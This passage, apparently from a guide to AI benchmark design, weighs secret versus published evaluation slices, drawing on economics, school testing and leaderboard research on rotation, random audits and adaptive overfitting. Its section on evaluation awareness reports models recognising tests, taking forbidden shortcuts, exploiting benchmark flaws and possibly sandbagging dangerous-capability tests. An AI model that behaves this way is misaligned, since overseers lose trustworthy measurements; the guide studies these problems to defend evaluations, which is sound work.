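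The alternative is a coin toss. The employer announces two formulas, one paying $\beta$ per unit for task 1 and $k\beta$ for task 2, and the other paying the reverse, with $k$ below 1. The worker chooses his efforts without knowing which formula will apply. If he dislikes risk, he evens out his efforts so that his pay depends less on the toss. As long as he does some of both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

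$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where $r$ measures how much he dislikes risk.

For example, suppose the hard task is 20% more burdensome than the easy one, with $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$. When $r$ is 4, the worker puts 0.23 units into the easy task and 0.19 into the hard one. When $r$ is 1, he puts in 0.31 and 0.12. When $r$ is below about 0.4, he ignores the hard task, so the toss achieves nothing.

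The toss also exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to pay him more to accept it. A published formula is better for her if any of these conditions holds:

- She knows which task he finds easier.
- He finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in the two measures are not perfectly correlated.
- He doesn't dislike risk enough for the toss to make him do both tasks.
- Her need for balance is no stronger than his preference between the tasks ($\delta \le \lambda$).

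Secret weights beat every published linear scheme in three limiting cases, provided that the employer values balance enough: when the worker only very slightly prefers one task to the other, when he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise, and when the measurement errors are either tiny or almost the same for both tasks. Numerical calculations away from these limits give similar results.

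Some of these conditions fit AI evaluations well. A developer usually knows better than the evaluator which slice would be easiest to improve, and the evaluator can reduce measurement error by using more questions. A company is probably risk-averse if a single verdict decides whether it can release a model. But if it can try again every week until the weights favour its model, it faces little risk, so an evaluator who relies on secret weights should limit the number of attempts.

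But the worker knows both tasks and both formulas, and only the outcome of the toss is secret. The result therefore supports keeping the weights secret when the slices are *published*, but it is little evidence about keeping the slices secret. It also doesn't cover published nonlinear formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that some nonlinear formula could always give the worker the same incentives at a lower cost to the employer, but they set such formulas aside as too complicated to describe and understand.

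Worst-group accuracy is a nonlinear formula that is easy to understand. In the two-slice model, publishing it also leads the company to split its effort equally. An evaluator who can test every slice should probably try publishing it before hiding any weights.

An earlier version of the paper also considered an employer who picks the formula after seeing the worker's results, which balanced the worker's efforts even more. An evaluator should be reluctant to copy this, because a company that failed could reasonably suspect that the evaluator had chosen the weights to make it fail.

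### Announcing what the test will cover

In the two-slice model, the company always puts in one unit of effort. In practice, secrecy can also change the total, because a company has less reason to repair a slice that may not count. Lazear (2006) studies this problem in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* by comparing school tests with speed traps. If police can watch only a few miles of road and announce which miles, drivers will slow down there. If the police keep the location secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the chance of a fine is too small to slow down for.

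In a hypothetical example, an evaluator can test two of ten slices, and a company loses $100,000 for each tested slice it fails. If the evaluator announces the two slices, the company will repair both as long as each repair costs less than $100,000. If the evaluator keeps them secret, each slice has a 20% chance of being tested, so repairing it saves $20,000 on average.

| Cost of repairing each slice | Slices repaired if announced | Slices repaired if secret |
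|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 0 |
| $150,000 | 0 | 0 |

Here secrecy can work even on a risk-neutral company with linear costs, because the company can buy as many repairs as it finds worthwhile instead of dividing a fixed budget. But when repairs cost $50,000, the company repairs none of the ten slices under secrecy. A higher penalty or more tested slices would widen the range of costs at which secrecy works.

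Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard gives better incentives to pupils who learn more easily. In AI evaluations, the effort needed to fix a weakness can differ between slices as well as between companies. If better Swahili answers require months of data collection, the evaluator should probably announce the Swahili slice. If a model fails when a question contains a typo, and a little extra training would fix that, keeping the slice secret is more likely than announcing it to lead the company to make a general fix.

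### When developers guess wrong

So far, the company has known the possible slices and their odds. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies people who must guess a secret rule from examples, and finds that secrecy can hurt the party that keeps the secret.

Their main example is a bank that decides on loans. In a constructed version, applicants with a credit score of at least 600 will repay and the rest will not, but anyone can add up to 100 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets its cut-off at 700. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone who starts at 600 or above can reach 700, and the bank approves exactly the applicants who will repay.

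Now suppose the bank keeps the cut-off secret and applicants guess 690. Those who start between 590 and 689 raise their scores to 690, and the bank rejects them all. Only people who already had 700 or more get loans, so a guess just 10 points too low ruins the bank's decisions. A guess of 710 does much less harm, because only those who start between 600 and 609 give up.

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the price of opacity. If $f$ is the bank's rule and $\hat{f}$ is the applicants' guess at it, then

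$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat{f}) - \mathrm{err}(f,f),$$

where the second argument is the rule that applicants respond to. The price is certain to be positive if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate. If the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. When it changes more than 10% of outcomes, it must therefore add more errors than it removes. Every changed outcome is a rejection that would have been an approval under the published rule.

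Hiding the rule can also lower the error rate, if most of the people who lose out are unqualified. In the experiments, though, it often raised the rate substantially. On simulated data, the increase was about 50 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and it stayed near 30 points even when their guesses were very accurate. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, it was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 points with 4,096. Applicants with few examples did worst. The bank wrongly rejected about half of the qualified people it would have approved under a published rule. The researchers also traced individual cases through Prosper's social network and found one applicant who would have been approved on her real details but changed them after seeing mostly rejections among her contacts.

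Unlike a loan applicant who opens another credit card, an AI company that teaches its model Yoruba makes a real improvement. But an evaluator could easily repeat the bank's mistake of keeping its rule secret while using a cut-off that made sense only if applicants knew the rule. For example, the evaluator might set a pass mark of 90% because companies train for the published slices, then apply the same mark to hidden ones. A company that prepared for Yoruba when the evaluator had chosen Zulu could then fail even though its model is good enough for users. Evaluators should base the pass mark for hidden slices on the scores of models whose developers had no chance to prepare for those slices.

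Ghalme and colleagues also show that a bank can again learn a good rule if it knows how applicants will respond. An evaluator can make responses more predictable by publishing the possible slices and the odds of each, and keeping only the final selection secret. This arrangement is closer to the conditions under which Ederer and colleagues found that secret weights can work.

### Public design and private content

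Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between full secrecy and full openness. They would keep a benchmark's content private, including the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the formula for combining scores. They would publish its design, which covers what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

This is a sensible default for most benchmarks. Without a public design, a test of "general intelligence" might consist mostly of coding questions, and nobody outside would know. If the design is public, outsiders can criticise that choice without seeing any live questions. Truong and colleagues give a reason to hide the scoring formula too. They argue that Chatbot Arena's published ranking method encourages companies to optimise for the ranking rather than for quality.

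Hidden slice definitions count as both design and content. The rule "questions that mix Swahili and English" is design because it describes what the evaluation measures, but it is also content because it selects questions and determines how the evaluator combines their scores. The proposal is also ambiguous about weights. Its definition of content includes the formula for combining scores, but elsewhere it lists scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to publish.

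An evaluator can resolve much of this by publishing a broad requirement and hiding the specific cases it will test. For example, it might require a model to answer at least 80% of factual questions correctly in every African language with more than ten million speakers, including when users mix languages, but keep secret which languages and mixtures will be in the next test.

The evaluator can't show that a secret mixed-language slice measures a real problem without describing the slice and so revealing it. The evaluator can publish this evidence after retiring the slice, but until then, outsiders have to take the slice's validity on trust.

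That trust may be misplaced, particularly if the evaluator has a commercial interest in the result. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it sells may resemble its tests, which would give its customers an advantage. Secret slices would make that advantage harder for outsiders to notice. An independent reviewer with access to the slices could check for it, as long as they don't work for any company in the test.

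A company that fails a hidden slice also has trouble contesting the result. Some answer keys may be wrong, or the language detector may have put the wrong questions in the slice, but the company can't check either without seeing the slice. An evaluator could show the company the questions it failed and then stop using them. This uses up test material, so it makes sense to plan for appeals from the start.

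Fair notice is a separate problem that arises even if every answer key is correct. A company can object that nobody told it mixed-language questions would count. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards in tax law and contracts are harder to game than specific rules. But a company should still be able to tell from the published requirement what kinds of failure could count against it. One way to check this is to show retired slices to people who have read only the requirement and ask whether each slice falls within it. If they often say no, the requirement is too vague.

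Supporters of full openness add that secrecy favours whoever has the best access to the evaluator. In the loan experiments, applicants who saw fewer decisions guessed worse, which supports this argument. In AI, a large company may hire former evaluators or submit many models, and several companies could pool their scores to infer what a fixed hidden test contains. A small developer can do little of this. If a secret slice has leaked to some companies, publishing it to every company is fairer than continuing to use it.

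### What existing programmes hide

The table compares six programmes. The AILuminate entry describes version 1.0. The other entries are based on Truong and colleagues, who relied on documents dated between 2006 and 2025, so an evaluator who wants to copy a rule should check that it is still in force.

| Programme | Hidden from developers | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety of chatbots) | Official and reserve prompts | Hazard categories, a tenth of the practice prompts, the rest on request |
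| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards institute NIST | Test images, often even after the evaluation, and some details of the tasks | Test protocols, error measures, results for each vendor, analyses of demographic bias |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Test sets, scoring thresholds, details within the broad categories | Broad task categories and general methods |
| SAT (US college admissions) | Live questions | Test specifications, reasons for the design, validation studies |
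| HELM, Stanford's language-model benchmark | Very little, apart from some medical items | Prompts, answers, scoring code, 42 scenarios and 7 kinds of measure |
| Chatbot Arena | Future prompts, which users write as they go | Logs of past prompts and votes, the ranking formula |

Every programme except HELM withholds most of its live items, but the categories are mostly public. SEAL comes closest to hiding its slice definitions, because it names broad areas such as coding and mathematics but withholds the details. The most serious conflict of interest that Truong and colleagues raise also concerns SEAL. NIST hides its images just as strictly but has more credibility, because it is a government body that sells nothing to the vendors it tests. How much secrecy people accept seems to depend heavily on which organisation is withholding the information.

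The SAT is the oldest precedent for publishing a test's design while keeping its questions private, but it is a weak one for reusing questions on AI models. Truong and colleagues point out that pupils remember only part of a test, while an AI company may receive every question in full. This approach also can't show whether a gain extends beyond the published topics.

### Choosing a level of disclosure

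How much to keep secret depends mainly on what the evaluator will use each slice for. This guide assumes the live items are always secret.

| Situation | Slice definitions | Weights and pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| The slice is the whole problem, such as one known jailbreak | Publish | Publish |
| Repairs are expensive and the evaluator can test only a few slices | Publish the few it will test | Publish |
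| The evaluator can test every slice it cares about | Publish | Publish, and score the lowest slice |
| The slices are samples of a broader failure | Publish the requirement and, if possible, a long list of candidates, but hide the selection | Publish a pass mark set on models whose developers had not prepared |
| Even a list of candidates would give the failure away | Publish only the requirement, and let an independent reviewer see the slices | Publish the scoring rule |
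| A failure carries a legal penalty | Publish, and use hidden slices only to trigger a closer investigation | Publish |

Weights are public in every row because secret weights are worth considering only when the scoring rule has to be a weighted average, the evaluator can't tell which slices are easy to fix, and the developer has few attempts and a lot to lose. Even then, the evaluator should publish the possible sets of weights and the probability of each.

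## Writing, sealing and rotating held-out slice definitions

An evaluator who decides to hide some slice definitions must write definitions worth hiding, keep them secret while the results still matter, and replace them when developers discover them. None of the six programmes in the comparison above clearly does all three. Even SEAL, which comes closest, is updated irregularly, according to Truong and colleagues. The procedure below therefore borrows its parts from school testing and machine learning competitions.

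### What makes a slice worth sealing

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose school tests that contain their own audit questions. They describe a test as a collection of "performance elements", meaning anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusions people draw from it. Solving linear equations is one element, and coping with multiple choice is another. An element's test weight is the change in the score $\zeta$ for a small change in performance $\pi_i$ on that element:

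$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}.$$

An element's inference weight is how much it matters to what people want to know, and people usually can't put a number on it. Teachers raise scores fastest by working on elements with high test weights. Scores become inflated when the elements teachers neglect have high inference weights.

A slice worth sealing therefore has a high inference weight and little or no weight in the published test. Koretz and Béguin suggest two kinds of audit question for such gaps: content audit items, which cover material the test usually leaves out, and style audit items, which cover the usual material in an unusual form. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told pupils that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, so they could try the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Pupils who had learned only this trick would fail on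 a triangle with other proportions. For a language model, a style slice might put the same factual questions in hurried text messages instead of exam prose.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the published requirement is the earlier one: 80% accuracy in every widely spoken African language, including on mixed-language questions.

1. List the attributes that could matter in use. User logs, complaints and speakers of the languages are better sources than the evaluator's imagination. The list might include language, mixing, dialect, topic, spelling, and whether the user typed the question or spoke it. Write down why each attribute might matter, because reviewers will ask.

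2. Turn the attributes into candidate slices with rules that a stranger could apply, such as "spoken questions that mix Yoruba and English". Ask two people to label the same 100 questions. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague.

3. Split the candidates by definition and not by item. Each rule goes, with all its items, either to the published side or to the sealed side. If half of the mixed Yoruba questions go into a practice set, developers know the rule even if the other half stay locked away. Let a lottery decide which side each rule goes to, so that a gap between published and sealed scores can't come from the evaluator having sealed the hardest ones.

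4. Check that no sealed slice is a copy of a published one and that none is irrelevant to use. For copies, comparing the scores of existing models isn't enough, because scores on different parts of a subject tend to rise and fall together until somebody starts preparing for one part. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) similarly treats validity evidence from low-stakes testing as inadequate for tests that hold people to account. A better check is to train a small model on the published slice. If its sealed score rises just as much, the sealed slice is unlikely to reveal a narrow gain. For relevance, look at how often such cases occur in real use and how much harm a wrong answer does.

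5. Fix the thresholds before testing any developer's model, along with the number of items, the scoring rule and the grounds for discarding an item. With 400 questions and a strict 80% pass mark, a model whose true accuracy is 80% fails about half of the time. If the evaluator wants only one such model in 40 to fail, the written rule should be "fail below 76%".

6. Deposit the rules, items and thresholds with a third party. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Outsiders can then confirm later that nobody moved the pass mark. The file should contain a long random string, since otherwise a developer could compute the hash of a guess like "questions in Zulu" and see whether it matches. The custodian needs to be independent. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in American school accountability wanted larger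 gains, and that audit items could only leave the gains unchanged or shrink them.

7. Release verdicts only, and preferably one verdict for the whole requirement. Ten separate verdicts for ten slices tell a developer far more.

8. Retire a slice once its definition is known, whether through a leak, an appeal or a good guess. Publish the rule, the items and the results, and treat it as a published slice from then on. The passenger-side crash test took this path from surprise to official rating.

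### What 20 verdicts give away

A developer who repeatedly submits a model, reads the verdict and changes the model gradually learns about the test items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) works out how much damage this can do.

For one model fixed in advance, the probability that accuracy measured on $n$ randomly drawn items differs from the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ (Hoeffding's inequality). With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 4.3 percentage points.

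Now let the developer adapt to the answers. After $k$ pass/fail verdicts there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so a developer following a fixed strategy can end up with at most $2^k$ different models. Dwork and colleagues prove that the probability of a misleading result grows by no more than that factor. Setting $2^k \cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40 + k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

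For 20 verdicts on 1,000 items, the margin of error is 9.4 points, so a model that scores 80% could have a true accuracy as low as 71%. For a single test on previously unused items, the margin would be 4.3 points and the lower limit 76%. The evaluator would need about 4,800 items to keep the margin at 4.3 points after 20 verdicts.

The same calculation shows why verdicts are safer than scores. All the figures below are for 1,000 items at 95% confidence.

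| What the developer does and learns | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Submits one model fixed in advance | 4.3 points |
| Submits 20 models, all fixed in advance | 5.8 points |
| Adapts to up to 20 verdicts, but the evaluator stops at the second fail | 6.7 points |
| Adapts to 20 verdicts | 9.4 points |
| Adapts to 20 scores, rounded to the nearest 5 points | 18 points |
| Adapts to 20 exact scores | 27 points |

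The third row uses an idea from SparseValidate, one of the paper's two methods. If nearly all the answers are the same, the exchange can take few forms, so it reveals little.

The other method, Thresholdout, is the better-known "reusable holdout". It compares a model's average score on open data with its average on hidden data. The developer learns only that the two are close or, if they differ, sees the hidden average with random noise added. The number of comparisons it supports grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the developer doesn't overfit too often. But both sets must come from the same population. An evaluator can therefore use Thresholdout to compare the public and secret items of a *published* slice, but not to compare a sealed slice with the published ones, because the sealed slice is designed to be different.

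### Verdicts reveal definitions sooner than they spoil items

Twenty pass/fail answers can, in principle, pick out one possibility from about a million. Suppose a developer has a list of 64 plausible slices and knows that the evaluator is testing one of them. The developer submits a variant trained to be bad at 32 of the slices. It fails only if the tested slice is one of those 32, so either result rules out half the list. By repeating this with the remaining slices, the developer can find the tested one in six submissions.

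Few companies would sabotage their own models like this, but ordinary development produces a weaker version of the same experiment, because some variants pass and others fail after training on different data. Writing new items doesn't protect against this, because they follow the same rule.

The 9-point bound doesn't cover this leak either. Once the developer has found the slice and trained for it, the score may still accurately measure performance on that slice, but the slice is no longer a fair sample of the broader requirement. An evaluator should therefore allow far fewer verdicts than the item bound permits.

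### The Ladder

The problem is more severe in machine learning competitions, because teams see their scores and can submit repeatedly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that uses random answers to yes-or-no questions. The attacker keeps the submissions that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 questions and 200 random submissions, the final entry would score about 60%, but it would do no better than chance on new questions. The attacker only needs to know which submissions scored above 50%, so pass/fail verdicts with a 50% pass mark would work just as well as scores.

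Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. When the leaderboard followed Kaggle's rules and reported scores to five decimal places, the final entry's score was strongly biased, while its accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed near chance.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again, so a lucky gain of a fraction of a point reveals almost nothing. With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the worst-case error grows roughly as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, while under Kaggle's rules the attack produces an error that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photography contest, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added randomness and improved the dependence on $n$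 from $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$.

These guarantees are weak at the scale of most slices. For 20 submissions and 1,000 items, the original bound allows an error of more than 30 points, so the case for the Ladder at that size depends on the experiments. The Ladder also fails if one team holds many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an evaluator should count a company and its affiliates as one submitter. Another drawback is that the Ladder hides declines, because a model that has become worse gets its predecessor's score. An evaluator using slices to look for displaced failures needs to see those declines.

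Actual competitors do much less damage than the attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found surprisingly little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest a reason: people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Test items may well be reusable more often than the worst case implies. The finding is less reassuring about definitions, because Kaggle's public and final scores typically come from two parts of the same test set.

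### How often to rotate, and how much

Koretz and Béguin recommend changing audit questions over time but do not say how often or what share to replace. An evaluator can work out both from the number of verdicts each slice has contributed to and the time a developer needs to act on what it has learned. The table shows the options for a hypothetical programme with 12 sealed slices and two rounds a year.

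| Replaced each round | How long each slice serves | New slices needed a year | Slices shared by consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 6 years | 2 | 11 |
| 4 of 12 | 18 months | 8 | 8 |
| 6 of 12 | 1 year | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 | 1 round | 24 | 0 |

Replacing a third of the slices each round is a reasonable starting point. Each slice then lasts three rounds, so if each developer gets two verdicts a round, a slice contributes to six of that developer's verdicts. Six verdicts were enough to find one slice among 64, but the search is much harder when each verdict covers 12 slices and a third of them change every round. Developers who release a new model every few months could still learn and exploit a slice within 18 months, so the evaluator should retire slices sooner if the signs described below appear.

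Replacing every slice each round would require the evaluator to write 24 good slices a year and would rule out direct comparisons between rounds, although it looks like the safest option. Koretz and Béguin reject a wholly unpredictable school test for the same two reasons.

They also show how to prepare a rotation in advance. In one of their designs, pupils answer three blocks of audit questions in the first year, before teachers have had time to prepare for the test. The second block returns in year two, the third in year three and the first in year four. Because the same pupils took all three blocks at the start, the evaluator knows how the blocks compare in difficulty. An AI evaluator can do the same by writing several sets of slices at once, running them all on the same models, and storing the sets that aren't yet in use.

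The weakness of this design is that the evaluator has to write the slices before knowing which shortcuts developers will take. Audit questions written two or three years later can target the shortcuts that have appeared, but by then there is no clean first-year comparison. A programme with enough capacity can write some slices at the start and add others later.

### Keeping rounds comparable

If a model scores 65% on one round's sealed slices and its successor scores 60% on the next round's, either the successor is worse or the new slices are harder. School testers separate these two effects by equating the tests. They repeat some questions, called linking or anchor items, and use the change in scores on them to estimate how much the pupils have improved.

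An evaluator can do the same with a few permanent anchor slices. In a constructed case, scores on the anchors rise from 70% to 80% between rounds. Equating treats the 10 points as real improvement, so the new model should have scored 75% on the old sealed slices. Since it scored 60% on the new ones, they must be 15 points harder. (Testing agencies use more elaborate models than this subtraction, but the logic is the same.)

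The conclusion is wrong if developers have trained for the anchors. If there was no real improvement, then the new slices are only 5 points harder, and equating has inflated every score on the new scale by 10 points. Koretz and Béguin warn that this can happen in schools, where preparation for ordinary test questions carries over to the anchors.

Their way around it is to give both old and new questions to pupils elsewhere who have no reason to prepare for either. This is expensive, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. AI evaluators have a much easier option, because they can keep old models. A set of frozen open-weight models, whose files the evaluator holds and nobody can update, can take every new slice. If their average accuracy is $R_{\text{old}}$ on the old sealed slices and $R_{\text{new}}$ on the new ones, then a new model's score $X$ converts to the old scale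 as

$$X_{\text{adjusted}} = X + (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}).$$

If the frozen models average 62% on the old slices and 57% on the new ones, the new slices are 5 points harder, and the 60% score should be adjusted to 65%. The estimate from the anchors was 75%, which is 10 points higher, so developers may have trained for the anchors.

The adjustment assumes that a slice that is harder for the frozen models is harder for the new model by the same amount. This becomes doubtful as the frozen models fall behind, so the evaluator should use several frozen models of different strengths and add newer ones regularly. Anchors remain useful as a second estimate. Leaving them out of the verdict gives developers less reason to prepare for them.

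### Signs that the secret is out

| What has gone wrong | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have inferred definitions from verdicts | Models gain more on long-serving sealed slices than on new ones | Give fewer verdicts and retire slices sooner |
| A developer has logged the test prompts | Its next model gains on the slices it was tested on, but not on similar sealed slices held back | Run the model on the evaluator's own machines, or use each slice once |
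| Evaluators and developers think alike | Outsiders who read only the requirement can name many of the sealed slices | Treat those slices as published and look elsewhere for ideas |
| New slices differ in difficulty | Scores of the frozen models shift as well | Adjust the scores |
| The model recognises the test | Its behaviour changes when the prompt says what the test measures | Make the items more realistic and compare them with real use |

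The first sign can be hard to interpret, since new slices may be harder. Comparing developers helps, because they all face the same new slices. Koretz and Barron made this kind of comparison among Kentucky's schools. The state reused some test questions, and they checked whether the schools with the largest gains did relatively worse on the new ones. They found no relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. Koretz and Béguin think this probably understates score inflation, because the new questions resembled the old. If verdicts are leaking in an AI evaluation, the developers who have received the most verdicts should show the widest gap between old and new sealed slices.

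*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit questions written specifically to detect score inflation. The trials used mathematics tests in three grades where inflation had already been documented. The questions worked as expected in many cases, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect.

Logging is the hardest leak to prevent when the developer will only allow tests through its own API. Sculley and colleagues propose a strict definition of a leak, under which a slice tested this way can serve only one round per developer. Mixing 400 sealed questions into several thousand ordinary ones makes the rule that defines the slice harder to spot, but a developer can still sort the log by topic and language. Scale AI is stricter and blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API.

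The third failure does not show in the scores, because developers who anticipate a slice do well on it from the beginning. To test for it before sealing anything, an evaluator can ask ten people who build models to read the requirement and list 30 slices each, and give the same request to several language models, since developers are likely to consult those too. If a third of the slices to be sealed appear on those lists, developers can guess that third without seeing the definitions.

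### When the model recognises the test

Sealing keeps a definition from the developer, but the model still reads every item and can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. For every model, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

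The resulting error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, emphasises the first problem and warns that it makes safety scores optimistic upper bounds.

OpenAI found the reverse when Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models heed warnings while they work.

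The model's guess about what the test measured seems to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised success substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. The test tasks only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

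A model may fail a sealed slice because it misread the purpose of an unfamiliar test, and the developer can't discover this without seeing the slice. The evaluator can check by running part of the slice with no stated purpose, with the right one, and with a wrong one. If the results differ widely, the score partly measures how well the model guesses the test's purpose.

A newer model may also react to being told that it is in a test. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this one comes from a single task. The added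 line also hints at the objective, which may be why the result differs from OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other tasks built to tempt it, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark.

Rotation helps only if the new slices are also more realistic. According to Infobae, OpenAI says each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Permanent anchors can therefore drift even if nobody leaks them. Testing the frozen models won't reveal this drift, because they are older and less likely to detect the signs of a test.

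The problem is smaller for slices that measure knowledge, because a model usually has no reason to answer a question about Yoruba farming differently in a test. Anthropic warns, however, that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. For slices that measure behaviour, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, and OpenAI has begun to track directly how behaviour differs between tests and real use. An outside evaluator can track this difference only if the developer shares records of real use, and should ask for that access before agreeing to run the test.

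## Drawing slices at random: how often and how many

A sealed slice is useful only until developers work out its definition, but a randomised audit doesn't depend on keeping definitions secret. The evaluator can publish a list of 40 slices, announce that it will test eight of them, and draw the eight after the developer has finished the model. The test items still have to stay secret.

Drawing slices at random from a public list avoids several problems with sealed slices. Developers know what could count against them, outsiders can criticise the list in advance, and a slice can stay on the list after use as long as the evaluator writes new items for it. As in the earlier model of a company dividing its effort, a developer who can't predict which slices will count has some reason to work on all of them.

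Each round needs an independent draw, even though working through the list without repeats may look fairer. If the evaluator tests eight new slices each round, everyone knows after four rounds which eight remain. A developer can also neglect a slice once the evaluator has tested it, until the cycle starts again.

### When the threat is large enough

A company that cares only about its average costs will repair a slice if

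$$q\,d\,L > c.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the audit includes the slice, $d$ is the chance that the test then exposes the neglect, $L$ is what the company loses if that happens, and $c$ is what it saves by not repairing the slice. If the evaluator draws $k$ of $m$ slices with equal probability, $q = k/m$.

With eight draws from 40 slices, $q$ is 20%. If $d$ is 90% and a repair costs $20,000, the repair is worthwhile only if the company stands to lose more than about $111,000 for each neglected slice. The company decides using its estimate of $q$, so an evaluator should publish $q$ if companies are likely to underestimate it.

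As in the earlier comparison of announced and secret slices, a small threat spread evenly can achieve nothing. If the loss is three times the cost of a repair and the test always exposes neglect, the company repairs a slice only when $q$ is above a third. Eight draws from 40 slices make $q$ 20%, so the company repairs none. If the evaluator cuts the list to 20 slices, $q$ rises to 40% and the company repairs all 20. The evaluator loses nothing by dropping the other 20, since the company wasn't repairing them before.

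Equal chances also waste draws when some repairs cost more than others. In another constructed case, 30 slices cost $10,000 each to repair and ten cost $40,000 each, and the company loses $100,000 for each neglected slice that the audit exposes. The cheap slices need a chance of being drawn of just over 10%, and the expensive ones just over 40%. That takes slightly more than seven draws a round on average, whereas equal chances would take more than 16. An evaluator who varies the odds should check that every slice still meets the condition, because developers will neglect the ones that don't. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) analyses a similar incentive, which arises when noise added to protect privacy gives the auditor weaker evidence about some failure categories than others.

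### The chance of catching something

If a company neglects $b$ of the $m$ slices, the probability that a draw of $k$ slices includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-b}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every neglected slice. The table uses 40 slices and eight draws, and assumes that the company neglects the same slices throughout.

| Neglected slices | Chance of drawing at least one | Over three independent rounds |
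|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% |
| 4 | 61% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Random audits are good at catching widespread neglect but poor at finding a single bad slice. When an audit has a 61% chance of catching a company with four neglected slices, each of those slices still has only a 20% chance of being tested. It would take 14 rounds to reach a 95% chance of testing a given slice. If a failure on one slice could do serious harm, the evaluator should test that slice every time and draw only the others at random.

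The table also shows a weakness in using a single penalty for failing the audit. Suppose the penalty is $200,000, however many slices fail, and each repair costs $20,000. Neglecting one slice saves $20,000 but costs $40,000 on average in penalties, so it isn't worth doing. But neglecting all 40 saves $800,000 and costs only $200,000. A company with ten neglected slices also has little reason to start repairing them, since fixing one lowers its chance of failing only from 92% to 90%.

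The penalty should therefore grow with the number of failures. One way is to test all 40 slices after any failure, at the company's expense, and penalise each one that fails. A company with ten neglected slices would then usually incur ten penalties, rather than the two it would incur from an average draw.

### Many slices or many items

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many slices briefly or a few thoroughly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

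$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

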